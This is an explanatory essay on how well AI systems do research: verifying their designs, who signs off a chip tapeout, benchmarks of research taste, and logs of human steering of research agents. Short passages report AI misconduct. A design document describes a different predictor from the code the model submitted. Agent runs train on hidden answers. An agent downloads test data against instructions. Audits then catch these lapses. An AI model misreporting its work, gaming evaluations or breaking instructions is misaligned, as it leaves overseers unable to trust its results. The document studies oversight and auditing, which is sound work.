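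Reviewers seem to judge research much more accurately when they can see how it was done. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit of research produced by two AI systems. Some of the research had hidden flaws in its methods. Audits that used only the manuscript were 53.7% accurate, and access to files from the research process raised accuracy to 81.5%. Because the data set was balanced, guessing would probably have scored about 50%. The finished papers therefore gave the auditors very little help in finding the flaws. A person who validates only finished results is in much the same position.

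*FARS* (2026) evaluates papers from a system that carries out whole research projects, using both reviews by recruited experts and an audit of each paper against its source files. It describes existing AI reviewers as unsuitable for catching invented references or methods that differ from the code.

Explanations need the same treatment. In one ArchEval run, Gemma's design document described a branch predictor with a single table of past outcomes, but the code it submitted had two such tables and a third to choose between them. The design may have been good, but anyone who approved it from the document would have approved a different predictor. An automated check could expose the mismatch by comparing the document with the code, or by removing the extra tables and measuring again.

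### How far machine checks go

Machines do best when someone can state a requirement precisely. One ArchEval problem allowed a cache policy only 256 bytes of storage for 32,768 pieces of cached data. A program counted every bit of storage in each submission and confirmed that even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had produced a policy within the limit, using exactly 256 bytes. In simulation, that policy was slower than LRU, with an IPC of 0.354 against 0.3747.

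Architecture 2.0's *Feedback, Evidence, and Trust* (2026) describes a series of such checks. Simple ones reject code that doesn't compile or has the wrong format. Functional tests reject designs that compute wrong answers, performance tests reject slow ones, and physical design tools reject those that would overheat or miss their timing. Each can reject designs that passed the previous checks. More detailed checks take more resources to run, but they aren't automatically more relevant. For example, even a perfect physical simulation of a chip running the wrong workload doesn't measure how the chip will perform in actual use.

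A formal proof can settle some questions that simulation can't. A simulator shows how a cache behaved on a set of recorded requests, while a proof can establish that, in a given model of the hardware, the cache returns the most recently written value for every possible sequence of requests. A program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the rules, so no one has to trust whoever wrote the proof, whether a person or a language model.

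The proof checker verifies the statement it was given, so a person can concentrate on whether that is the right statement. This leaves much less to check when the statement takes a page and the proof takes a thousand. But if the statement assumes a single processor and the real chip has two that can write to the same memory, the chip can return old data even though the proof is correct. A performance claim is even harder to state as a theorem, because "faster on the programs our customers will run" depends on facts about customers.

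The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket is an extreme example of a check that didn't cover the real conditions. Architecture 2.0's *Architectural Claims and Design Loops* (2026) recounts that the rocket's engineers reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a faster trajectory, which produced a number too large for one of the software's conversions. The navigation system shut down, and the rocket destroyed itself about forty seconds after launch. More testing under Ariane 4's flight conditions would not have found the fault.

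### Who commits to the chip

Someone eventually has to decide to send the design to the factory, a step engineers call "tapeout". A software company can often fix a bug overnight, but a bug in a finished chip may require a respin, in which the design is corrected and manufactured again. That costs millions of dollars and takes months. Architecture 2.0 concludes that a named person must be responsible for the tapeout decision, however much of the work AI does. The book recommends letting systems explore freely when mistakes are easy to undo, and requiring stronger evidence and more independent checks as mistakes become harder to undo.

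The book gives a reason for each duty it reserves for people. Some reasons depend on what AI can't yet do well, while others would apply to any machine.

| Duty | The book's reason | Would it still apply if AI judged better than any architect? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what the system can see and change | The system may ignore or oversimplify whatever is missing | No |
| Setting the goal and constraints | The design must serve a real purpose, not just an available benchmark | Partly: AI could spot a bad benchmark, but the purpose is the company's |
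| Setting the standard of evidence | It depends on the cost of being wrong and on the organisation | Partly: AI could estimate the risk, but the owners have to bear it |
| Rejecting or committing, and answering for it | Someone must accept the risk and the consequences | Yes, while only people and companies can be held liable |

Suppose a respin costs $20 million, and an extra check would reduce the chance of needing one from 10% to 7%. The check would save $600,000 on average. A good enough AI system could estimate these figures better than an architect and recommend the check if it costs less than $600,000. But a start-up that one respin would bankrupt might sensibly pay far more. How much more depends on how much risk its owners will take, which the system can learn from them but not from the design.

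The book's most striking case is better evidence for independent checks than for human ones. Researchers had published methods that they said could predict which chemotherapy would work for a cancer patient, and clinical trials used them. Two outside statisticians found that the analysis rested on mislabelled and shifted data and that the predictions were worthless. By the time anyone acted on their objection, 117 patients had enrolled. The book's lesson is that someone with the power to stop a project must see the evidence before the commitment is made. But a machine with the power to halt the trials might have protected the patients just as well if it had rerun the analysis in time.

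Liability is a stronger reason for having a person, but that person doesn't have to be the best judge of the design. In the August 2026 revision of the book, evaluators establish what the evidence supports, lead architects answer for the technical recommendation, and a named authority decides whether to go ahead and accepts the remaining risk. That authority could be an executive who has never designed a cache. If AI came to make better technical recommendations than the lead architects, a company could still have a person accept the risk, but this would do little to prevent a bad chip unless that person could recognise weak evidence.

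Something like this already happens in research. For *More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), an AI agent wrote the analysis scripts, calculated the statistics, drew the figures and drafted the text. The three authors each checked 30 of the 90 software patches in the study and reviewed the analysis and text. For one of the research questions, AI models classified the data and checked one another's work, and no person checked the classifications. The authors take full responsibility for the paper, including that part.

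## Choosing which questions to study

Good tests and a responsible sign-off can't rescue a project that set out to answer the wrong question. Research taste is the ability to predict which questions or experiments will prove worth the effort. A rough way to write down that prediction is

expected worth = (chance of an answer × value of the answer) − cost

Someone choosing the next experiment within a project mostly has to estimate its chance of success and its cost, because the project's goal already settles what is valuable. The result arrives in hours or days. Choosing the question also requires estimating its value, and it may take years to find out whether that estimate was right.

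Suppose two questions each take 1 unit of effort. The first has an 80% chance of an answer worth 2 units, so its expected value after subtracting the effort is 0.6. The second has a 10% chance of an answer worth 30, so its expected net value is 2, and it is the better choice. If its answer were worth only 10, its expected net value would be zero and the first question would be better.

During 2026, AI systems became good at choosing experiments. There is less evidence on how well they choose research questions, and the two most direct studies seem to conflict.

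### Choosing the next experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave AI models and human experts the same eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. To separate judgement from coding skill, they split the work:

1. The Researcher, who is the model or person under test, describes an experiment in words.
2. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 processor and reports the score.
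3. The Researcher reads the report and describes the next experiment.
4. The run ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours by the clock, and hidden test data determine the final score.

The unit of measurement is the compute multiplier, the processor time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the processor time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2.

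The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. At least two experts attempted each problem, and only the best attempt counted as the baseline. This is a demanding standard because each model's figure is an average of six runs per problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the baseline with a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before that.

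Final scores rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because progress on a problem usually flattens out. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that stays just 0.05 ahead reaches 1.00 in 20 hours and earns a multiplier of 2, although its work is only slightly better. So the three-month figure measures how quickly models are getting faster at reaching a good result, not how quickly taste in general is growing. It is also based on eight problems and less than a year of releases.

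Another of Jaffe and Sherburn's tests is closer to the definition of taste. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. They measured the error relative to how much scores usually changed between experiments. Guessing the previous score gave an error of 0.61, and random variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models' error is about halfway between these figures and is falling by only 0.05 a year. Better prediction is therefore probably not the main reason for the sudden rise in the multiplier, although a small improvement could save a lot of processor time.

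The models were also weak at telling real improvements from chance. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much the score varied between identical experiments, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was luck.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify the experts' submissions and 540 of the models' final submissions. It found no component that was new to the literature in either group. Among the experts' submissions, 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined published parts and 8% modified a published part. Invention may not help much on problems where a person can make good progress in 40 hours.

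Every Researcher in the main experiment also received a clear problem and a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts still had the score, so the result doesn't show that people cope better without one. With only four problems, the drop could also be due to chance. Choosing a question means working with even less guidance than Claude had on those problems.

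### Choosing the question in political science

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had models choose the research question as well as the design. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, is named after Jim Snyder, a leading political economist who advised Hall's doctorate. They gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 Snyder papers as examples of good taste. Each model then tried 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics, and together they produced more than 260 usable proposals.

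The graders were AI models and PhD candidates in American politics who didn't know Snyder's work well. They saw pairs of unlabelled proposals, one from a model and one condensed from a highly cited Snyder paper. For each pair, they judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly. They also judged which study would teach us more about something important, assuming nobody knew the answers yet.

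GPT-4's research designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. From January 2026, almost all new frontier models beat him on design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, where an accident or quirk of the rules creates groups that are otherwise alike. The graders still rated the models' proposals substantially lower than his on the importance of the question.

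Both results should be discounted somewhat. The design comparison is biased in the models' favour. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and standards for this kind of research have risen since. He also had to complete his studies with records he could get, whereas the graders judged the models on plans alone. A plan for a natural experiment can look excellent even if the records it needs no longer exist.

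The comparison of questions favours Snyder. It uses the most cited papers from his long career, and readers probably cited them partly because they liked the questions. The models' proposals were not selected this way. A fairer comparison would use a set of Snyder's untested ideas, and Hall and Myers say they would like to run it.

They also report that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. They suggest that there may be no fixed standard for a good question in this field, or that people may value a question because a person thought of it. Disagreement alone can't explain the result, because the models would have won about half the comparisons if every grader had chosen at random. Either the graders shared a preference too weak to detect reliably from how often they agreed, or the AI graders were more consistent than the people.

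A benchmark based on one scholar can show change over time because every model was tested on the same papers, and the improvement in design is large. It is much weaker evidence of whether AI has good taste in political science, since someone who studies political history or runs surveys might prefer quite different questions. Hall and Myers chose one style of research because they doubted that a single measure of quality could cover the whole field.

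### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) relied on whole research communities rather than one scholar. The researchers had six models write more than 90,000 proposals in total, based on the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. They then compared the proposals with papers that people published between January and August 2026. A language model judged whether a proposal and a paper had the same problem, motivation, approach or research plan.

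On this measure, the models' proposals reached only 18% of the level at which the 2026 papers matched one another. The proposals matched human papers on problems far more often than on approaches. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning a known problem into a concrete approach. This looks like the reverse of the SnyderBench results, where the models were good at designs and weak at questions.

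The disagreement is smaller than it looks. With no assigned topic, Llama 4 Scout matched 7.1% of the human papers in machine learning systems on the problem and 0.8% on the approach. But human papers also match one another much more often on problems (28.3%) than on approaches (4.0%). Relative to those rates, Llama did about equally badly on both. Zhong and colleagues broke down the results this way for one other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but in most cases it fell further behind on approaches and plans than on problems. None of their six models was among the strongest available, while SnyderBench included Claude Fable 5.2.

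The studies also measure different things. When a model chooses the same problem as other researchers, that shows only that people were already working on it, whereas SnyderBench's graders judged whether the question was important.

Matching is a poor guide to quality. Eleven reviewers scored 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which.

| Average score out of 100 | 2026 papers | All AI proposals | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
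|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 13.5 | 51.0 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 17.7 | 63.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 55.5 | 67.2 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 35.9 | 61.7 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | 22.5 | 46.9 |

Llama's proposals matched the most human ideas and got the worst ratings, while DeepSeek's matched very few and came close to the human papers overall. These averages are rough because there were only 16 proposals per model.

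The largest gap between people and AI was in expected success. Part of this gap may exist because the 2026 papers describe projects that had already worked well enough to write up. Reviewers labelled the AI proposals as AI-generated in 86% of reviews, so any prejudice against machine-written ideas could also have affected the scores.

A reviewer's opinion of a proposal is a forecast, and carrying out the idea can prove the forecast wrong. Zhong and colleagues cite studies by Si and co-authors in which experts at first rated model-written ideas above human ones, but the advantage narrowed once researchers carried out the ideas. SnyderBench's graders also judged unexecuted plans, so its design results warrant some caution.

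Models seem to be worse at judging proposals than at writing them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, while the estimated agreement among the researchers was 77%. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 such tests, so Fable 5 barely beat guessing. But the researchers' judgement is a noisy standard too, since they reached 77% only after discussing their disagreements, and only on pairs where they felt strongly.

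Models' research ideas also lack variety, a problem that appears only when they produce many. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) finds that models' ideas cover a substantially narrower range of problems and contributions than human ones, even when each idea seems reasonable. In *IdeaTaste*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 16.9 out of 100 for the diversity of its ideas on machine learning systems, against 85.0 for the human papers. Assigning topics and letting the agents read one another's proposals raised the score to 53.3. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals still left the models well short of the human level. A laboratory that let thousands of copies of one model choose their own questions might therefore get the same few questions many times over.

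Individual proposals can still be good. Given only the general area of automated research, Gemini proposed an agent that tries to disprove an AI scientist's hypotheses before accepting them. A 2026 paper by human researchers tackled the same problem. One reviewer gave the two the same overall score, 75, and rated Gemini's version higher on soundness and expected success. This comes close to an AI system choosing a question that experts valued, but Gemini came out in July 2026, so the paper may have been in its training data.

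Claude Haiku 4.5's training ended before 2026, so the same doubt doesn't apply to it. One of its proposals, for finding recurring patterns in a model of an environment, also scored 75 overall. For this proposal, the software assigned a broad topic and the model chose the problem. The reviewer thought it was a human paper but gave it only 40 for expected success.

### Famous problems were already good questions

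On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. Only 78 of the solutions were counterexamples. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), so it published results for roughly 9% of them. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. These problems include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

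These results show an extraordinary ability to answer questions that mathematicians had already judged important. The mathematician Henry Wilton, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), wrote of open problems that "the value they have is the value we have given them."

Language models can also rank existing problems. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) combines models' judgements of which of two problems is more important. But its criteria include a problem's fame and place in its field, so the ranking partly reproduces what mathematicians already think.

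The results do make it less important to choose well among known problems. A mathematician who may spend years on a problem has to pick carefully. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. When attempts take so little computation, a laboratory can try thousands of problems and keep whatever works. The same approach would be much harder in processor design, where a single full simulation can take 12 hours.

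A list of questions has to exist before anyone can try everything on it. Nicholas Williams, also quoted by *Proofs and Prompts*, points out that mathematicians have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, expects AI tools to lead mathematicians to new questions. AI would then be a source of questions, even if people still chose which ones to study.

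New questions can also be valuable when nobody has asked for them. When the Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians had not asked for OpenAI's work, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) imagined the mathematician G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan about his strange new identities. The comparison is a little unfair to Ramanujan, because he came up with his own identities, while OpenAI's model mostly worked on problems people had posed.

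Long proofs do involve some choice of question, because a mathematician has to decide which smaller results to prove along the way. OpenAI's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem is an example. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Earlier attempts had stalled on finding a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof avoids that step and relies on two other new results from the same release. If the model chose to prove those results for this purpose, it showed taste that is easy to check, because the choice can be judged by whether the final proof works.

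Another result in the release shows how quickly the value of a question can change. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the important zeros of the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari calling this "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without the full hypothesis. Four other papers in the release build on it. Just over six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis, which made the weaker result unnecessary for the zeta function itself.

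## What people contributed when they stayed in the loop

After a good question is chosen, someone may still have to notice a mistake, change course or stop during the weeks of work that follow. In 2026 several groups published logs of what people told AI research systems during that work. The longest log covers a month-long entry in a biology contest, and the team credits short human messages with much of the progress. But in a one-day project in AI interpretability, the study of how models work inside, the agent found its improvements with almost no direction.

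### A month on the Virtual Cell Challenge

The Virtual Cell Challenge asks teams to predict how human cells respond when an experimenter turns down a single gene. For each of three unnamed cell lines (populations of cells grown in a lab from one source), the organisers release untreated cells and a list of 300 genes. Teams submit 400 predicted cells per gene, and a hidden grader compares them with real cells. Predicting the average response every time scores 0, and matching a repeat of the real experiment scores 1. Each team gets two official results a day. After the contest closes, the organisers score each team's last entry once on three new cell lines.

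*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry by a two-layer system. In the lower layer, a program called Praxist runs several research agents in parallel. In the upper layer, a general assistant running on Claude Opus 5 starts and repairs the searches and writes the brief for each new one. One researcher steered the campaign by typing messages to the assistant. Praxist's developers also updated the program during the campaign.

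Over 34 days, the system ran 4,550 experiments on its own tests and made 47 official submissions. Its official score rose from 0.1041 to a best of 0.2344. The final entry scored 0.2342 (123rd of 1,458 teams), and 0.2199 on the new cell lines (102nd of 807). The winning team scored 0.4720 and 0.4399, about twice as much. The campaign cost an estimated $7,703, excluding the researcher's and developers' time. Of that, $4,040 was for processor time and the rest was for language models.

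### Rebuilding the proxy

Two official results a day can't guide a search that fully evaluates about 45 candidates a day, so the system needed a proxy. In every version of the proxy, the system hid some public cell lines from training, predicted them as if they were new, and scored the predictions with the contest's six metrics.

| Hidden cells | In use from | Problem that prompted the change | Correlation with official score |
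|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines similar to the training data | Day 0 | (first version) | 0.24 |
| A stem cell line unlike the training data | Day 2 | The first version gave 0.33 to an entry that officially scored 0.10 | 0.79 |
| The same stem cells with noisier measurements | Day 17 | An official gain of 0.0115 looked like a loss of 0.010 | 0.88 |
| Nine lines, each hidden in turn | Day 28 | The final model would train on the stem cells too | 0.76 |

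The change on Day 17 shows how much of this work the assistant did. Laboratories measure a cell by counting its RNA molecules. The stem cells had about 54,000 counts each and the contest's cells about 20,000, which made the contest's measurements noisier. Because the grader adjusts for noise, the same prediction scored differently on the two sets of cells. The assistant noticed that the proxy and the grader disagreed, traced the disagreement to the difference in counts, and randomly discarded counts from the stem cells until they had about as many as the contest's cells. People, by contrast, had chosen the cell lines for the first and worst version of the proxy in their starting instructions.

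The correlations make the proxy look more precise than it was. Each correlation uses whichever submissions had a score on that version of the proxy, and submissions that differ a lot in quality are easy to rank, but late in the campaign most changes moved the official score by only a few thousandths. The first version correctly predicted whether a change would help in 2 of 6 cases and the last in 7 of 10, but random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time. An extra test on six other cell lines predicted a gain of 0.0192 from a change that lowered the official score by 0.0033.

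The search also had a common problem with proxy measures, in that a high score didn't always reflect real ability. One model trained on the hidden answers and scored almost as well as a repeat of the real experiment, and 11 later variants inherited the fault. The assistant added automatic checks for such leaks and discarded the affected runs.

### The metric that stayed at zero

The official score is the average of six metrics. One of them, mse, compares the predicted change in a cell's gene activity with the real one. Its raw error is roughly

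raw error = 1 − 2ρc + ρ²

where c measures how well the directions of the two changes agree (1 if they are identical) and ρ is the predicted size divided by the real size. The grader gives a score of zero to any raw error above 0.989. With c at 0.5, for example:

| Predicted size ÷ real size | Raw error | Score on this metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

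Shrinking the prediction from 1.5 to 1.0 improves it but leaves the score at zero, so a search based only on the score gets no signal to keep shrinking it. In one early run, all 108 complete results scored zero on this metric.

On Day 5 the researcher pointed out that the metric was always zero and asked the system to lower the error. The next day the system added the raw error to the proxy as a separate objective. The researcher made the point four times before an official entry moved the metric on Day 8. On Day 9 a new entry raised the best score from 0.1339 to 0.1787, a gain of 0.0448 and the largest of the campaign.

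Wang and colleagues call this the most valuable human input and conclude that interpreting official results helped more than proposing methods. The published scores support a weaker conclusion. The mse metric contributed about 0.019 of the 0.0448 gain, and a metric that checks whether each prediction best matches its own gene contributed about as much. The winning entry also used a generative model to predict the direction of the change, and on Day 6 the researcher had suggested trying generative models. The largest gain therefore followed both an observation about the results and a suggestion about methods, but the team credits only the observation.

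This observation also may not have needed a person. A few lines of code can flag a metric that has had the same value 108 times in a row, although someone has to think of adding them.

### What the researcher's messages did

The researcher typed 302 messages to the assistant. Wang and colleagues sorted them by hand and counted 178 as steering, with a median length of 10 words.

| Kind of steering message | Messages | Total words |
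|---|---|---|
| Changes to the research software or how it runs | 42 | 668 |
| Status checks | 34 | 193 |
| Decisions about submissions | 32 | 568 |
| Research directions | 29 | 1,165 |
| Go-aheads, such as "continue" | 21 | 77 |
| Corrections and rules | 20 | 326 |

The total of 178 overstates the human contribution because it includes 55 status checks and go-aheads that left the current plan unchanged. But it also leaves out the two major updates that Praxist's developers released during the campaign and the researcher's direct edits to the assistant's standing instructions.

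The assistant followed six rules after the researcher stated them once. These rules could be written down and checked, and they included submitting nothing without a request and never resubmitting an old entry just to restore a rank. The researcher had to repeat guidance about how to spend computing time and effort. He or she asked the assistant to use idle processors 14 times, including four times after it had built a job queue for that purpose, and asked it to keep exploring after a small success about 13 times. One likely reason is that a rule about submissions applies at a definite moment, whereas using an idle processor well requires first thinking of an experiment worth running.

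Vague messages could still lead to specific discoveries. On Day 12 the researcher complained that two days had passed without a gain and asked the system to research more widely. The assistant then read the public code behind the grader's metrics and realised that its own predictions understated how much the response differs from gene to gene. By Day 16, correcting this had raised the best official score by 0.0147. A specific suggestion was to try a published method called PIE, which passed all four local tests but lowered the official score by 0.0054.

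Some of the improvement came from people giving up control. Early in the campaign, the researcher had to approve each submission, and the agents held candidates back until one looked clearly better. They got only one official result in the week after the large gain on Day 9. On Day 21 the researcher made it a standing rule to use both daily submissions, and the number of official results doubled. Quality hardly fell. Of the submissions that were hoped to set a new best, 10 of 15 did so before the rule and 13 of 21 did afterwards. The assistant also stopped waiting for permission to start new runs. Together with a software update, this raised the share of time with a search running from 76% to 96%.

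The system could also work alone. In its longest stretch without a message, about 21 hours, it logged 259 evaluations and combined four refinements into an entry that raised the best official score by 0.0067.

Progress required more messages and more money as the campaign went on. The researcher sent about 11.5 steering messages per 0.01 of gain in the first 11 days and 19.1 in the last 13, an increase of about two thirds. Messages per day fell from 7.8 to 4.4, but the gains shrank faster. The computing cost per 0.01 of gain rose more steeply, about sixfold, from $170 up to Day 9 to $1,080 after it, although this comparison divides the campaign at a different point.

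All this evidence comes from one campaign with no control. Wang and colleagues can show that a gain followed a message, but the system might have found the same improvement on its own a few days later. Reaching the big gain on Day 9 cost about $1,220, so six runs of that part of the campaign, three with the message about the stuck metric and three without, would cost roughly as much as the original month. Because the contest is over, the runs would have to be scored on public cell lines hidden from the system instead of by the official grader.

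### Seven schedules of human advice

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, come closer to a controlled comparison. Their system takes a research idea through 23 stages, from literature search to finished paper. They ran it on 10 topics under seven schedules of expert advice. Scripts supplied the advice, and no live person took part. Any two schedules that covered the same stage gave the same advice there.

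| Mode | When advice arrives | Stages with advice | Valid papers | Mean score out of 10 | Accepted papers from 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Never | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypotheses, design | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final check | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Gate-Only | Literature, design, final check | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | Literature, hypotheses, design, analysis, draft, final check | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
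| Thorough | Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Valid papers had a mean score of 5.08 with late advice and 4.28 with early advice, but each led to three accepted papers from the same 10 topics. A paper needed a score of at least 5 for acceptance. Because the means cover only valid papers, they overstate the performance of modes that often failed to produce one.

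Early and late advice seem to solve different problems. On one topic, early advice cut an experiment from 240 combinations of settings to 60, which the system had time to run. Late advice kept the paper's claims in line with its measurements but could not supply results the experiments had failed to produce. CoPilot provided both kinds of help.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed interventions beat approval at every step, and they suggest that approvals at unimportant stages add noise. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their set-up. Step-by-Step covers all six of CoPilot's stages and should have received the same advice there, so the extra approvals would have had to lower the average by two points. CoPilot also paused for advice when the system was uncertain, which may account for part of the gap. Chance may account for much of the rest, because a difference between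 seven and five accepted papers on 10 topics could easily be luck. The paper also describes the interventions inconsistently, since its text gives 19 for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step.

Results also varied between runs. In a separate test, the team ran the system three times per topic without advice and kept the best result, which raised the mean score from 4.03 to 5.62. Repeated runs can apparently replace some of the advice, although only three of the 10 papers reached the acceptance score. On a larger set of 25 topics, where judges scored the experiments and their analysis instead of the finished papers, CoPilot scored 0.648 and the system without advice scored 0.596. Better analysis of the results accounted for about four fifths of that difference.

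One topic closely resembles the stuck metric in the Virtual Cell campaign. The system had to compare methods for choosing a model when data are scarce. Without advice, it tested eight methods and got exactly zero bias for all of them, which made the comparison useless. The software flagged the identical results, but the run continued and the system wrote the paper. A check for invented numbers didn't catch this because the zeros were real measurements. In CoPilot mode, the system received scripted advice to make sure the methods gave different results, and it was able to compare them in the new paper. Since the software had already detected the problem, the advice mainly got the system to act on it.

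That paper's score rose from 4 to 8, but the score came from the pipeline's own final check, one of the stages at which CoPilot receives advice. Judges who saw only the finished papers would better gauge the improvement.

### A day with almost no direction

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) provides the contrary case. Pando is a benchmark that tests whether tools for looking inside a language model help to predict its decisions. The team asked Claude Code to improve an agent that makes these predictions. Claude Code tried 78 versions in 25.5 hours, for about $600, and raised accuracy on the development test from 78.0% to 83.4%.

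People gave 22 inputs during that time. Fifteen were about setting up and managing the process, three encouraged or suggested directions, one clarified a rule, and three involved code that people had written or checked. Zhong and colleagues list nine breakthroughs and report that no human input directed the agent to any of them. The list is slightly inflated because it includes the starting version, which people had chosen, and a final bug fix that left accuracy unchanged.

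Two very similar nudges had opposite results. After 21 experiments with small changes, the team told the agent to "try more radical approaches". It then generated simple candidate rules from the examples, and this version was the first to beat the best existing tool on the development test. Almost seven hours later, the team asked for "ground-breaking ideas from first principle", and the agent spent the next 4.5 hours on methods that all lowered accuracy. General encouragement can get an agent to abandon an approach that isn't working, but it contains no information about what to try instead.

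Even the successful nudge may explain only part of the breakthrough. At about the same time, people noticed that the processors were mostly idle and rewrote the evaluation program to run five times faster. The agent used the faster program from its 22nd experiment onwards, so the breakthrough came just as the agent could start testing ideas more quickly. Idle processors were also the most frequent complaint in the Virtual Cell campaign.

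The agent made progress even though the team withheld advice about methods. An expert's suggestion might still have helped, since the final agent beat the best existing tool by only one to two percentage points, mostly within the margin of error.

### Approving plans and choosing hypotheses

*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) records 16 human interventions in a materials science project that used about 970 hours of processor time. The system studied how molecules on copper and zinc surfaces, like those used to make methanol, change which metal is exposed. People set the question, made three technical corrections, imposed one rule about methods, changed the goal twice and made nine decisions where the plan branched. The system turned the technical corrections and the rule into reusable instructions, and the problems they addressed did not come back. Written rules also kept working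 in the Virtual Cell campaign.

An AI system did some of the interpretation that the researcher had done in the Virtual Cell campaign. Its draft paper claimed that the shape of the surface reversed the effect of the molecule formate, which drew zinc to a flat surface but pushed it away from a stepped one. An auditing agent found that formate also covered more than twice as much of the flat surface as of the stepped one. New calculations to test the claim showed that formate draws zinc to both surfaces when it is sparse, so the system withdrew the claim. A person approved moving computing time from another calculation to this test.

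That approval doesn't show that the project needed a person at that point. The published list mostly records people agreeing to a plan, and Fei and colleagues ran the project only once, so nobody knows which of the nine decisions would have gone differently without human input.

The one rule about methods had a more visible effect. A person told the system to reject any calculation with an energy shift above 0.5 electronvolts, treating a shift that large as a sign that the surface had rearranged. This removed 8 of 25 results, and the main finding, that 14 of the remaining 17 cases push zinc below the surface, depends on this exclusion. The later formate calculations include a shift of −0.65 electronvolts, which the rule seems to exclude.

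*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă et al., 2026) lets scientists intervene between rounds of research by choosing, editing or replacing the next hypothesis, which agents then test. On one task, predicting how mutations affect proteins, the model from a steered run reached a median rank correlation of 0.551 with laboratory measurements, compared with 0.531 for the model from an autonomous run. The steered run's model did better on 134 of 217 sets of measurements.

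The difference between the two models is statistically significant, but with only one run of each kind, the test can't show that steering caused it. A plausible explanation is that a machine-learning scientist with experience of proteins steered the system towards learning the effects of mutations directly from measurements, while the autonomous run combined scores from existing models. The useful human input here was apparently a technical idea, a kind of input that Wang and colleagues found less valuable.

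An astronomer also steered the system through 16 rounds and 190 model configurations to build a model that estimates the distances of galaxies. The model scored 0.971 at telling nearby galaxies from distant ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.954 for a model that used only images. There was no autonomous run for comparison, so the astronomer's share of that improvement is unknown.

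People can contribute only if they understand what the system has done. In a small study, Queen and colleagues planted errors in a paper the system had generated and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers had only the paper and code, and they found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the full research record and an agent that could answer questions about it, and they found an average of 3.5. In an earlier round of the protein project, an audit agent discovered that the system had downloaded test data against instructions, and the team went back to a clean checkpoint.

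### Why the logs differ

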